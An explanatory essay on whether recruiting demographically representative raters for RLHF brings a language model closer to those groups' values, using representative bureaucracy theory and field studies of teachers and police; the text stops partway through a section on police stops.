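# Does a demographically diverse pool of human raters give a model those groups' values?

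## How human raters shape a model, and what representation means

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. These people are raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), and the raters who contribute to a dataset make up its rater pool. A common proposal is to recruit raters who match the public demographically, so that the model will reflect the public's values.

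In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, on feedback from about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue for wider recruitment in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They reason that what people notice and object to depends partly on their social position, so a homogeneous pool has blind spots that only come to light by contrast with other viewpoints.

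Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, turned the proposal into a training method. They started with a public dataset of 1,394 raters in several countries and used US population statistics to set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then drew 145 raters who together met the quotas, using a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies, and trained only on those raters' judgments. Another version kept the whole pool and weighted each rater by their chance of being selected. Sana and colleagues concede that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". How much that matters depends on how training turns raters' judgments into a model's answers.

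### From two answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but it doesn't reliably answer questions well, so developers train it further. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of the choices this involves. A user writes in a panic about having to give a presentation tomorrow. One blunt answer is that the user will be fine and should practice the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer answer calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, suggests one quick practice run and a couple of points to settle on, and encourages the user to rest. Neither answer is false, so the choice depends on whether a frightened person needs comfort or a push.

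Preference data are records of such choices. A rater sees the prompt and both answers and picks one, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that one early Anthropic interface had eight steps, but the researchers reduced each judgment to a win for A or B before training. The winning answer need not be good, because the rater only compared it with one other answer.

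In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these records to train a reward model, a second network that is usually built from the language model itself and gives each answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters picked score higher than the ones they didn't pick. The language model then writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point.

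Before this stage, the InstructGPT contractors also wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues then used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 for the reinforcement stage, which had no human labels. Raters therefore influence the model through the reward model's extrapolation from their choices. If they mostly picked the warm answer for the nervous speaker, the reward model may also score warm answers higher when the subject is debt or a dying parent, even though no rater saw those answers.

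Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Developers train the language model directly on the pairs of answers to make the picked answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the model's starting point. The raters' task stays the same.

Language models now produce many of the preference judgments that once all came from people, at far lower cost. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know how much of the data comes from each source. Changing who the raters are can affect only the part that humans supply.

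### Passive and active representation

Scholars of public administration have studied a similar question for about eighty years. In research on representative bureaucracy, they examine whether public bodies staffed like the population serve that population's groups better. Riccucci and Van Ryzin, in *Representative Bureaucracy*, trace this research to Donald Kingsley's 1944 work on the English civil service. Kingsley argued that the bureaucracy had to reflect Britain's change from an aristocratic society to a more middle-class one.

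The field's basic distinction, between passive and active representation, goes back to a 1968 book by the political scientist Frederick Mosher. Passive representation means that the staff resemble the population in traits such as race, gender or class. Active representation means that they make decisions that serve the people they resemble. In the standard theory, whether passive representation leads to active representation depends on how much the shared identity matters to the decision (salience) and how much room the rules leave officials to decide (discretion). Meier (2019), in *Theoretical Frontiers in Representative Bureaucracy*, points out that representation is a process and can fail, because officials may act for a group and achieve nothing for it. A group can also do better without anyone representing it, for instance because clients change their behaviour when the official looks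 like them.

A pool of raters likewise has passive representation when its members resemble the population, and active representation when their judgments move the model toward the interests or values of the groups they come from. Recruitment secures passive representation, but the proposal is meant to achieve active representation. Meier's caution about unearned benefits also applies, because a model may suit a group even if the raters contributed nothing. The developers may have written the guidelines with that group in mind, or the original training text may already have leaned that way.

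In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls a pool of raters diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its makeup roughly matches the population's. A pool with equal numbers from ten ethnic groups is diverse, but it is representative only of a country where the ten groups are the same size. A representative pool of 145 people would include only one or two members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the public. Coyne argues that diversity matters more when the goal is to spot harms that outsiders would miss, and representativeness matters more when the goal is to estimate what a community thinks.

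Actual rater pools tend to match the public on some traits and not on others. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 people in the UK and the US, spread over 22 strata of location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, judged 28 models. Their judgments were used to test the models, not to train them. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of judgments about AI-generated images, researchers recruited raters by gender, ethnicity and age. They accepted only fluent English speakers in the US or the UK who had at least a technical or community college education, a strong approval record on the recruiting platform and a willingness to view harmful content. That pool is diverse, but it is not a cross-section of either country.

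Quotas also leave gaps. Sana and colleagues set the share of each trait separately, so a panel could contain the right proportions of women and of Catholics but no Catholic women. Only 56 of the 145 people on their panel for the US public were in the US. González Barman and colleagues also question whom a pool should mirror. A panel that represents the whole world seems hardly feasible to them, and choosing a smaller population is already a decision about whose values count.

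### Values and ratings

A person's values are commitments about what matters, and they hold across many situations. A rating is one choice between two texts on one occasion. Ratings are evidence of values, but the same rating can come from different values. One rater might pick the warmer answer out of compassion, and another might pick it because its advice is more useful. Raters are also limited to the answers they are shown, so a rater who dislikes soothing talk can't record that when both answers are soothing.

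Raters' working conditions may also affect the preferences they record. Lambert lists as open questions whether professional raters who are told to apply a set of preferences follow the instructions or "their innate values", and how repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" and suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to reward different answers than they otherwise would. A worn-down rater might choose the warm answer for reasons that have little to do with conviction. Colleagues often share the same conditions, so their judgments could shift together, and hiring more of them would not average the shift away. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data yet.

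### The chain from a population to a model

For a group's values to reach a model through its raters, five conditions have to hold.

1. **Resemblance:** the pool resembles the population.
2. **Difference:** the groups hold different values on the matter at hand.
3. **Freedom:** raters are free to express those values in their ratings.
4. **Aggregation:** the rule that turns many raters' judgments into one training signal preserves the differences.
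5. **Training:** the training process carries them into the model's behaviour.

In the nervous speaker example, suppose a quarter of a country's adults belong to a community that values plain speaking and finds soothing talk condescending, while everyone else prefers the warm answer. A developer wants 100 raters to compare the two answers.

Resemblance fails if the developer hires two people from the community instead of 25. It can also fail with all 25, because they may all be college-educated people who do online piecework and may no longer share their neighbours' taste for bluntness.

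Perhaps the community wants plain answers about money but comforting ones about nerves. Then the 25 raters pick the warm answer to this prompt, like everyone else. Nobody loses anything, because the community had no separate view to represent.

Raters lose the freedom to use their own judgment if the developer instructs them to prefer whichever answer shows more empathy. The 25 can follow that instruction while disagreeing with it. Screening has the same effect when the developer drops raters whose choices often differ from its own. Coyne calls this self-defeat, because a developer who wants ratings to reflect community standards undermines that aim by removing people who disagree with the designers.

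If the 25 raters from the community vote as they think, the blunt answer gets 25 votes and the warm one gets 75, so a majority rule records a win for the warm answer. It would record the same result if the pool included nobody from the community and the vote were 100 to 0. Many developers collect only one judgment per comparison and hold no vote, but a reward model must still fit the conflicting judgments with a single score.

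Even training on records that keep the split may not make a model more plain-spoken. The blunt answer in the example is also the shorter one, so the model may learn to be brief but keep its soothing tone. It may also become plainer only on questions about presentations, or later training on other data may erase the change.

Recruiting affects only resemblance. If any of the other four conditions fails completely, the developer can bring the community's share of the pool to exactly 25 percent without moving the model any closer to the community's values. More often, presumably, each condition holds in part, and each shortfall further reduces the community's influence on the model.

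### Which evidence bears on which condition

Documents from AI labs describe who the raters were, what instructions they received, and how the developer screened them and combined their answers. For real systems, these documents are the best source on how closely raters resemble the people they are meant to represent and how freely they could choose their answers. They also give some information about aggregation. They cannot show what the same raters would have chosen with more freedom.

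Rating studies test for differences between groups by having people from each group rate the same answers. If a study finds no difference, the groups may agree, or the task may have left them no room to disagree. To learn how informative a group label is, researchers can also try to predict individuals' ratings from their demographic traits, or ask the same person twice. Two groups may differ on average even though people within each group disagree almost as much as people in the whole population do. In that case, a rater recruited for a demographic trait will often hold a view that differs from the group's average.

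Researchers can use mathematics to study aggregation on its own. They start with a given disagreement among raters, make assumptions about how raters choose, and derive what a rule for combining the ratings does to that disagreement.

Training experiments address the question most directly because researchers can change only the raters and measure the effect on the model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and trained separate models on the ratings of contrasting groups, such as liberals and conservatives. The models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. So a model trained on only one group's ratings can come to reflect them. A mixed pool is a harder test because the groups' judgments compete.

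Sana and colleagues ran a test of that harder kind, in which another AI model ranked answers against 75 principles drawn up by about 1,000 broadly representative US adults. The model trained on the 145-person panel beat the one trained on the full pool 61.8 percent of the time, and it kept its lead after a shorter training run. The version that reweighted the whole pool won only 52.0 percent of the time. Both versions are designed to match the same demographic mix on average, so the mix probably explains only a small part of the panel's lead. Another possible explanation is luck in the single draw of 145 people.

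Audits compare a finished model's answers with how groups answer opinion surveys. They measure the outcome that people care about, but they can't show whether the raters caused it, because a model's apparent opinions also depend on the text it first learned from, the developer's guidelines and later training.

Field studies of public institutions examine a similar process, from the hiring of teachers or police officers to the results of their work. Meier describes decades of this evidence as mixed. It bears most directly on difference and freedom, because officials, like raters, work under instructions and may or may not share the views of the groups they resemble. It is less useful on aggregation, because a teacher's decision affects a particular pupil, while raters' judgments are combined to train one model for everyone.

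## Theory from public administration: when staff act for people like them

The theory of representative bureaucracy began as an argument about power. It takes its name from Donald Kingsley's 1944 book on the British civil service. In *Contingent Representativity*, Groeneveld and Van de Walle (2009) remark that people remember the book's title better than its content. They read Kingsley as arguing that a civil service has to represent the dominant forces in society, because a new governing party cannot achieve anything if its officials oppose it. Most people today would call a civil service that matched only the dominant class highly unrepresentative.

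Kingsley assumed that officials' origins influence their decisions. According to a review in *Partisan Review* (1945), he blamed the Foreign Office's "mistakes" of the 1930s on its conservative class composition. Meier (2023), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Social Equity*, credits the political scientist Norton Long with spelling out the assumption's two steps in 1952: people's origins and experiences shape their values, and their values shape the decisions they make in office. Either step can fail, because two people of the same background may want different things, and an official may have to apply a rule they dislike.

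Frederick Mosher distinguished passive from active representation in 1968, in a discussion of about three pages. He did not think anyone had shown that the first leads to the second, writing that "we know too little" about how a person's background relates to their behaviour in office. He still saw some value in a staff that mirrors society, as a symbol of openness. But he warned that active representation "run rampant" would threaten orderly democratic government, because the sum of many special interests is not the general interest.

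Others shared his doubt. *Unrepresentative Bureaucracy*, an article in the British journal *Sociology*, argued that research on the origins of senior officials assumed without examination that what people absorb before they take the job is vital to their later attitudes. Thompson (1976), in *Minority Groups in Public Bureaucracies*, found American scholars divided. One thought it too much to assume that hiring more minority officials would have more than a marginal effect on active representation, while another expected such officials to mirror their group's wishes "whether overtly or subconsciously". Thompson searched the literature and concluded that minority officials do act for their communities under certain circumstances, which researchers still had to identify.

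### Meier's model

Kenneth Meier's 2019 essay combines the answers into a contingency theory, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. Staff act for people like them only if the shared identity is salient and they have discretion over decisions that bear on it. A loan officer may be free to set her own hours and manage her own files, but if a formula determines who gets a loan, that freedom doesn't help farmers from her community. Meier gives social class in the United States as an example of an identity with low salience, and he expects the motive to represent it to be close to zero. Kingsley had based his whole argument on class, so an identity that matters in one country may matter little in another.

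Meier writes the theory as an equation:

AR = b1·PR + b2·C + b3·C·PR

AR is active representation, which he measures by the benefits that reach the group. PR is passive representation, usually the group's share of the staff. C is some feature of the context, such as the amount of discretion. The three b's are numbers that a researcher estimates from data, and a full version adds an error term for everything the equation leaves out. The last term multiplies context by the group's share, so one extra percentage point of staff from the group changes the outcome by b1 + b3·C. The effect of hiring therefore depends on the context.

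Suppose a housing office awards hardship grants. AR is the number of extra grants per 100 applications that go to a minority group, compared with an office that has no staff from the group and gives officials no discretion. PR is the group's percentage of the staff. C runs from 0, where a formula decides everything, to 1, where the official decides everything. Let b1 be 0.02, b2 be 5 and b3 be 0.5, and suppose the office raises the group's share of the staff from 10 to 30 percent.

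| Discretion (C), invented | Extra grants at 10% of staff | Extra grants at 30% of staff | Gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 9.4 |

The same recruitment drive yields 9.4 extra grants per 100 applications where officials have wide discretion and 0.4 where they have none. The b2 term is the effect of discretion when no staff belong to the group. It is positive here, as it would be if the other officials were sympathetic to the group, but it could as easily be negative if they used their discretion against it.

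The small b1 represents a benefit that grows with the group's share of the staff even when the staff have no discretion. Their decisions can't have produced that benefit, so it must have come about in some other way, perhaps because applicants from the group filled in their forms more fully for an official they trusted.

Meier says that C should include both salience and discretion, since both are necessary. One simple way is to multiply them, so that wide discretion has little effect if officials seldom think of the shared identity as relevant to the case. An office with discretion of 0.9 and salience of 0.1 then has a C of 0.09, and the same recruitment drive produces only 1.3 extra grants.

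A developer that recruits raters by quota is setting passive representation, the demographic makeup of the rater pool. The people who write the rating guidelines and pick the prompts strongly influence the conditions under which raters act for their groups. The choice of prompts matters because a question about sorting a spreadsheet, for example, is unlikely to make anyone's religion or ethnicity salient.

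### Why an official may not take up the role

An official may not act for the group even when the identity is salient and the official has room to decide. In Meier's account, the main barrier is that organisations train employees to adopt the organisation's values and back the training with promotions and punishments. Unless an agency exists to serve a disadvantaged group, it generally tries to suppress values that come from race, gender or other sources outside the organisation. Yun (2020), in *Politics of Active Representation*, adds that this training continues throughout a person's employment and competes with whatever they learned in their community. Yun treats officials as self-interested people who choose the amount of representation that suits them best, given the disadvantages it brings them at work.

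Sally Coleman Selden, who studied a US farm lending agency in the 1990s, showed that officials also have to see themselves as representatives of a group before they act for it. Race correlated with that view of the role, but some minority officials did not think it was their job to represent minorities, and some officials from outside those groups did. Recruiting raters by demographic quota would therefore admit people who belong to a group but don't see themselves as representing it, and might turn away outsiders who do.

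Meier then considers what incentives staff have to take on the role. Sometimes the organisation benefits and has reason to reward them. Under the No Child Left Behind law, American schools had to meet standards for every subgroup of pupils, so a teacher who raised minority pupils' results helped the whole school. A police force benefits when a Spanish-speaking officer can gather information in a Latino neighbourhood. In other cases the reward is internal. People who enter public service out of compassion or a concern for social justice may see helping their group as part of what they came to do.

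Officials weigh these rewards against the risk of trouble with superiors. Meier expects them to act for their group more when the departure from normal procedure is small, just as a traffic officer will let a driver off for going 5 miles an hour over the limit but not for 40. He also expects more of it from people with secure jobs, spare time or a strong record, since a superior's displeasure would harm them less. Many raters are contractors or pieceworkers, which on this theory should make them cautious. If they believe that an unusual judgment could lose them future work, it is safer to give the answer they think the developer wants.

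Officials also ration their help, because demand exceeds what they can supply. Meier compares them to a combat doctor who treats the casualties for whom treatment will make the difference. They may favour clients who will put in effort themselves, clients in the greatest need, or clients who share several of their identities. A Black woman from a poor family may feel a stronger pull toward someone who matches her on all three counts than toward someone who matches on one. Researchers therefore can't just add the effect of being Black to the effect of being a woman. They also need a term for the combination, and the total number of terms grows quickly, from seven for three identities to fifteen for four. Raters don't ration in this way, because they judge whatever prompts the developer sends them. But they also have several identities, and a quota for one doesn't show which one a rater will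 have in mind.

Meier speculates that a group may gain more when a glass ceiling keeps its members out of management. If women can't become managers, talented women stay on the front line and finish their work with time to spare, while the weaker managers above them supervise less closely. Both effects should increase representation at the front line. Raters are at the bottom of the hierarchy that produces a model, but the argument gives little reason to expect more representation from them, because it depends on loose supervision and spare time.

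### Critical mass

According to a popular idea, a minority has no influence until it reaches a certain size. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied a corporation where 20 women worked in a sales force of about 300, and she put the threshold at roughly 15 percent. Women were tokens in a culture that men set until their share passed that threshold, when they could begin to change the culture.

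Meier finds little support for the 15 percent figure in public administration. Minority and female teachers appear to affect outcomes even when there are very few of them, as do front-line staff in several other agencies. The evidence for a threshold is better for minority managers, but that threshold is closer to 25 percent, and one study of women administrators rejected the idea of a threshold. *Critical Mass Theory Revisited* (2005) examined three American state legislatures over four years and also found that women actively sponsored legislation even where they held far fewer than 15 percent of the seats.

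The concept itself may cause some of the confusion. *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation* (Childs and Krook, 2008) argues that later scholars often misread Kanter. *Critical thoughts about critical mass in representative bureaucracy* (Meier and Xu, 2023) calls the evidence modest and mixed. *Critical mass condition of majority bureaucratic behavioral change in representative bureaucracy* (Li, 2024) argues that researchers need to settle how a critical mass is supposed to work before they look for the threshold.

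The statistics can also mislead. If a group's influence rises in a straight line with its share, a researcher who tests only for influence above 15 percent will often "find" a threshold that isn't there. Meier's remedy is to estimate

AR = b1·PR + b2·Z + b3·PR·Z

where Z is 0 below the suspected threshold and 1 above it. If PR counts percentage points from the threshold, b2 measures a sudden jump at that point and b3 measures a change in slope. When both are zero, there is no threshold and the straight line was right all along.

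Meier's example of the sudden jump is a legislature with strict party discipline, where a party has no influence until it holds a majority. Rater pools that decide by majority vote resemble that legislature more than they resemble Kanter's sales force. In the nervous speaker example, the 25 raters who wanted the blunt answer could not change the recorded winner because the other 75 all preferred the warm one. Had those 75 split 40 to 35 in favour of the warm answer, the 25 would have decided the result. The number of raters a group needs therefore depends on how everyone else votes, and when people rate alone at home, it does not depend on members gaining courage from their numbers.

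### Help that officials give and help that clients give themselves

A group may benefit from staff who resemble it even if those staff never favour it. In his 2023 article, Meier separates several routes to such a benefit. The official may decide an individual case differently, or may press the agency to change a policy that harms the group. Colleagues from other groups may behave differently because they work alongside the official, which Meier calls contagion. Clients who see an official like themselves may cooperate more, report more crimes or study harder, which researchers call symbolic representation.

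Most studies can't tell these routes apart, because they only correlate the makeup of a staff with the results for a group. *Is Active Representation an Organizational-Level Process?* notes that few quantitative studies have tried to distinguish the mechanisms. In 2019 Meier used "active representation" as shorthand for any benefit to the group the staff resemble, but he called this a simplification, and his 2023 article keeps such benefits separate from active representation. In interviews, some of the teachers whose pupils did better said they treated every child alike.

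Symbolic representation of the usual kind is impossible for raters, because a chatbot's users never meet them and can't respond to their accent, age or skin colour. Some of the benefit that researchers have found in schools and police forces may depend on such contact, and that part gives no reason to expect a benefit from a diverse rater pool. Contagion between colleagues can happen only where raters discuss their work, and raters can press for a change of policy only if they can reach the people who write the guidelines. A rater working alone on fixed instructions can act for their group only by judging the answers differently.

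A diverse rater pool might still have a weaker, symbolic effect. Mosher thought a representative civil service signals openness, and people may similarly trust a model more if its developer announces that its raters mirror the public. They would do so even if its answers had not changed, so their trust is not evidence that the model reflects their values.

### The neutrality objection

Many people would object to officials acting for their own group, even if representation does work that way. Lim (2006), in *Representative Bureaucracy: Rethinking Substantive Effects and Active Representation*, sorts the ways a representative staff can affect outcomes and concludes that only partiality, or favouring one's own group, is morally controversial. Lim doubts that partiality even helps minorities and thinks public services should generally reject it. The objection is strongest where officials already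 hand out benefits along ethnic or family lines. Groeneveld and Van de Walle credit Lim with showing how active representation could invite clientelism and abuse of power if transferred to developing countries.

Meier replies that no bureaucracy is neutral to begin with. He says critics compare a civil service that is ideal only in theory with the worst cases of favouritism, when they should compare real agencies that resemble the public with real agencies that don't. The US Department of Agriculture was created to serve farming interests, and the Department of Commerce to serve business. Even strict rules only move the bias from officials to the law. The American Social Security retirement system applies precise standards that leave officials little room for favouritism, but the original law left out domestic and farm workers, who were more likely to be Black, so even perfectly impartial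 officials would have excluded them.

He also puts the burden of proof on the critics. He knows of no study in which a more representative agency left the majority worse off than the minority, and of several in which everyone gained. That is a fair point about the evidence so far, but researchers have mostly studied groups that started a long way behind, where such a reversal was least likely. Even if no institution is neutral, whether adding another bias offsets the existing ones depends on who already has influence.

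The reply applies partly to AI training. InstructGPT's contractors and researchers had preferences too, so a developer that declines to diversify its raters keeps one set of preferences in place and can't claim to be neutral. Detailed guidelines work like the Social Security law, since raters can apply them faithfully and still reproduce any slant in them. The evidence that nobody loses applies less well. A better teacher can help every pupil in the room, but when two groups of raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a model that gives everyone the same kind of answer can satisfy only one group.

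### Fair treatment or advantage

Meier also suggests that officials who appear to favour their group may actually want equity, and would stop once the group had its fair share. He imagines a school where Black pupils are 20 percent of the total but 10 percent of those in gifted classes. A teacher who wants equity and a teacher who wants as much as possible for Black pupils would both push for more places, so nobody could tell them apart. As the figure neared 20 percent, the first teacher would ease off while the second kept pushing. On a graph, the first pattern is a curve that flattens and the second is a straight line. Some evidence fits the curve. In England and Wales, for instance, adding minority officers made the largest difference in police forces whose practices had been the most unequal.

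The test has limits. "Equity" can mean equal access, equal results or services in proportion to need, and the flattening would come at a different point under each definition. An official who wants to make up for injustice in the wider society would keep pushing past 20 percent, and the test would not distinguish that official from one seeking advantage.

Raters could hardly follow the equity pattern. Unlike a teacher, who can count the pupils in the gifted class, a rater sees one prompt and two answers and has no way to know whether the model already leans toward the rater's group. The rater therefore can't tell when to ease off. Only the developer, who can see the totals, could keep the balance.

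### From officials to raters

The first question is whether the developer wants raters to represent their groups. Coyne distinguishes three jobs a rater might do. On the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. On the *evidence* model, they help the designers find something out, such as whether an answer is harmful or what the community thinks of it. On the *authority* model, they are a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the designers have reason to follow even when they disagree. Coyne says that if the job is extension, complaints that the pool is unrepresentative are misplaced, because the designers would do best with raters who think as they do.

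The authority model is the closest to active representation. It requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the public, and that the designers in some sense consent to be bound by the raters' judgments. The instructions show which role the designers have in mind for raters. A question about what best fits company policy calls for extension. A question about what most people would find offensive calls for evidence, and raters must set aside their own view to report other people's. Asking a rater to weigh two values "as a representative of the community" confers authority. But designers often ask only which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and Coyne suspects that raters then choose different roles without knowing it. Selden's finding about how officials view their role suggests the same, since people who share a background but understand the task differently will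 judge differently.

Developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of good data. That makes sense if the question has a correct answer. But Coyne points out that if the aim is to record what a divided public thinks, there is no reason to expect much agreement, and a developer that insists on it will treat real differences as errors.

A developer can use Meier's conditions to judge whether raters are likely to express their group's values. But while a caseworker's grant goes directly to the client, an aggregation rule and a training run combine each rater's choice with thousands of others. Meier's conditions were not meant to explain what happens to the group's values in that step.

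| Condition for officials | Question about a rater pool | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Salient identity | Do the prompts raise matters on which raters' group membership affects their view? | Partly. Officials often meet the client, while raters see only text. |
| Discretion linked to that identity | Do the guidelines leave open the choices on which groups differ? | Partly. An official's choice settles a case, while a rater's choice is one input among many. |
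| Training into the organisation's values | Do examples, tests and feedback teach raters to judge as the developer would? | Yes. |
| Acceptance of a representative role | Do raters think they speak for themselves, their community or the developer? | Yes, and the instructions often don't say. |
| Rewards | Does anything encourage raters to record a view that few others share? | Partly. Raters never see whether their group benefited. |
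| Risk and job security | Could an unusual judgment cost a rater pay or future work? | Yes. |
| Seniority | Do members of the group help write the guidelines and choose the aggregation rule? | Partly. Officials may rise to such posts, while raters usually work outside the developer's hierarchy. |
| Critical mass | Is the group's share large enough to change the combined result? | No. The threshold depends on the counting rule and on other raters' votes, not on workplace culture. |
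| Influence on colleagues | Do raters from different groups discuss their judgments? | No, where raters work alone. |
| Clients' response to similar staff | None, because users never meet raters. | No. |
| Easing off once treatment is equitable | Does anyone track how the model already treats each group? | No, for raters. Only the developer can see the totals. |

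## Field studies of public institutions: what changed when the staff changed

Early researchers used surveys to test the first step in Norton Long's account, from people's backgrounds to their values, and the results were discouraging.

In *Representative Bureaucracy and Policy Preferences* (1976), a survey of US federal executives, Kenneth Meier and Lloyd Nigro found that an executive's agency predicted their policy views better than their social background did. *Lipstick and Logarithms* (Keiser, Wilkins and colleagues, 2002) cites this result to support the idea that working in a hierarchy leads officials to think of themselves mainly as members of the agency.

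The survey implies that an executive's department is a better clue to their opinions than their race, sex or class, for example when an executive at the Department of Agriculture favours farm subsidies. It doesn't explain why, since people who want to help farmers may apply to that department, or employees may come to share its views after twenty years there. Executives are also a hard test for the theory, because they have had longer than other staff to absorb their agency's outlook, and in the 1970s so few of them were women or members of minorities that there was little to compare. Keiser and colleagues add that the issues on which women hold a distinct view change over time, so a result from 1976 may not hold for later executives.

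Few raters spend decades with one developer, so most have less time to absorb its outlook. But detailed instructions could have a similar effect much faster.

Even where background predicts opinion, the traits recruiters usually count may not be the best predictors. In *Political Diversity in U.S. Police Agencies*, Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) used a 2016 national survey by the Pew Research Center to train a model to predict people's answers to 21 questions about policing, such as whether the police treat groups equally. They then split each prediction into the contributions of party, race, age and other traits. Party contributed the most on 12 of the 21 questions, and on average it contributed about as much as race and political ideology combined. For a police force or a developer recruiting people to capture views on policing, party would therefore be a more useful trait than race,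 though race would also help.

Staff members' opinions may differ from the decisions they make. Most later researchers compared the makeup of a staff with what happened to the people it served, without measuring the staff's values.

### Women teachers and girls' mathematics

Before 2002, studies had linked minority officials to better outcomes for minorities but had found no such link for women. Keiser and colleagues suspected that researchers had studied the wrong policy areas. One earlier study had examined housing loans for farmers, where men and women had no obvious reason to differ. Keiser and colleagues instead studied girls' mathematics, because girls tend to fall behind boys in it as teenagers and teachers work with little supervision.

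The data covered 607 Texas high schools from 1995 to 1998. Boys' pass rate on the mathematics exit exam was 4.1 percentage points higher than girls'. After controlling for the shares of Black, Latino and poor pupils, teachers' pay and class size, each additional percentage point of women among mathematics teachers was associated with an increase of 0.055 percentage points in the girls' pass rate. An increase of one standard deviation in a school's share of women (a typical difference between schools) predicted a gain of about one percentage point, or a quarter of the gap.

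The gap itself would close by less than that, since boys also did better where more of the mathematics teachers were women, though their gain was smaller. One possible reason, which Keiser and colleagues mention, is that women with mathematical talent had fewer other careers open to them, so the women who taught mathematics may have been better teachers than the men. If so, some of the girls' gain had nothing to do with sharing their teacher's gender.

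The researchers found no relationship in grades 3, 5 and 6, before girls usually start to fall behind, and took this as support for the theory. Two facts weaken that support. Texas elementary schools have no specialist mathematics teachers, so the comparison there means little. The relationship was also nearly as strong in grade 8 (0.053) as on the exit exam, although Texas girls were still doing as well as boys at that age.

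The study also tested whether the effect depended on how closely teachers were supervised. In schools where each administrator oversaw more than 14 teachers, an extra percentage point of women on the whole teaching staff was associated with 3.4 more points on girls' average SAT score, compared with 0.8 where supervision was closer. For advanced placement exams, which earn college credit, it was associated with 0.89 percentage points more girls passing under looser supervision and almost no difference under closer supervision. Both results fit the idea that staff need discretion for the effect to appear. On the mathematics exit exam, though, the difference between looser and closer supervision was small enough to be due to chance. Women in management were expected to strengthen the effect. They did for most of the other outcomes, but on the mathematics exam the effect was weaker where there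 were more women in management.

These figures are for whole schools, so they don't show whether any particular girl had a woman as her teacher. Keiser and colleagues chose that level because a girl might work harder after seeing a woman teach mathematics to another class, or women on the staff might press the school to change its policies. But school-level data can't separate these effects from each other, or from the effects of anything else that distinguishes schools that employ more women.

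A much broader study had less favourable results. Meier reports that he, Seung-Ho An and Miyeon Song analysed individual pupils' results on international exams in 44 countries. Girls with a woman as their mathematics teacher did significantly better in five countries, significantly worse in six, and not clearly better or worse in the other 33, despite samples of several thousand pupils in each. In 44 conventional significance tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result in each direction, so the effects in some countries are probably real, but the Texas finding does not hold generally. The six negative results came from Bahrain, Jordan, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Meier suggests that where the state segregates the sexes, giving girls women teachers may be part of how it keeps them subordinate.

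### Women police officers and sexual assault

In policing, researchers expected the effect of officers and victims sharing a gender to be clearest in cases of sexual assault. Meier and Nicholson-Crotty (2006), in *Gender, representative bureaucracy, and law enforcement*, followed 60 US urban areas over eight years and found more reports of sexual assault, and more arrests for it, where women made up a larger share of the police. This looked like success both in victims coming forward and in the police acting.

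*Blue First and Foremost* (2022) uses far more data and confirms only half of the earlier result. It combines nine federal surveys of police agencies between 1987 and 2016, with about 23,000 observations, and links them to crime records. It criticises the earlier work for using large urban areas and county-level figures, since 71 percent of American police departments serve fewer than 10,000 people and individual agencies make the arrests. The average agency had 8 percent women, 29 reported rapes per 100,000 residents and 9 arrests. After adjustment for agency size and other differences, agencies with more women received more reports of rape but made no more arrests. The share of women had no consistent relationship with reports or arrests for violent crime in general.

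The study's explanation is that a victim can decide alone to report a crime, but an arrest also depends on supervisors, other officers and prosecutors. A woman who wants to pursue a case may not be the officer assigned to it, and she may feel pressure to show male colleagues that she is one of them. The study also reanalyses records from individual officers in Chicago and finds that women made no more arrests for sex crimes than men.

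The data count only reported rapes, so a higher count could reflect more crimes rather than a greater willingness to report them. Most agencies appear in only one of the surveys, so the researchers cannot track what happens after a department hires more women. Other differences between places could therefore explain the higher counts. A town with a large university, for example, might both employ more women as officers and encourage more victims to report.

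The economist Amalia Miller and a co-author studied American police in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the University of Virginia, areas with more women officers had more reports of domestic violence but fewer killings by partners and fewer repeated attacks. Killings are harder to hide than assaults, so a change in reporting alone could hardly explain this pattern. Miller suggests that women on the force may have led whole departments to take domestic violence more seriously. If so, part of the benefit came through male colleagues.

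### Minority officers and police stops

Studies of race and police stops have reached opposite conclusions. In 1999, after the Macpherson Report on racism in the police, the British government set targets for recruiting ethnic minority officers in each of the 43 forces in England and Wales. According to Personnel Today's *Police Service urged to introduce local targets to boost diversity drive*, 20 forces had met their targets about ten years later, while London's Metropolitan Police had reached 8.2 percent against a target of 25 percent.

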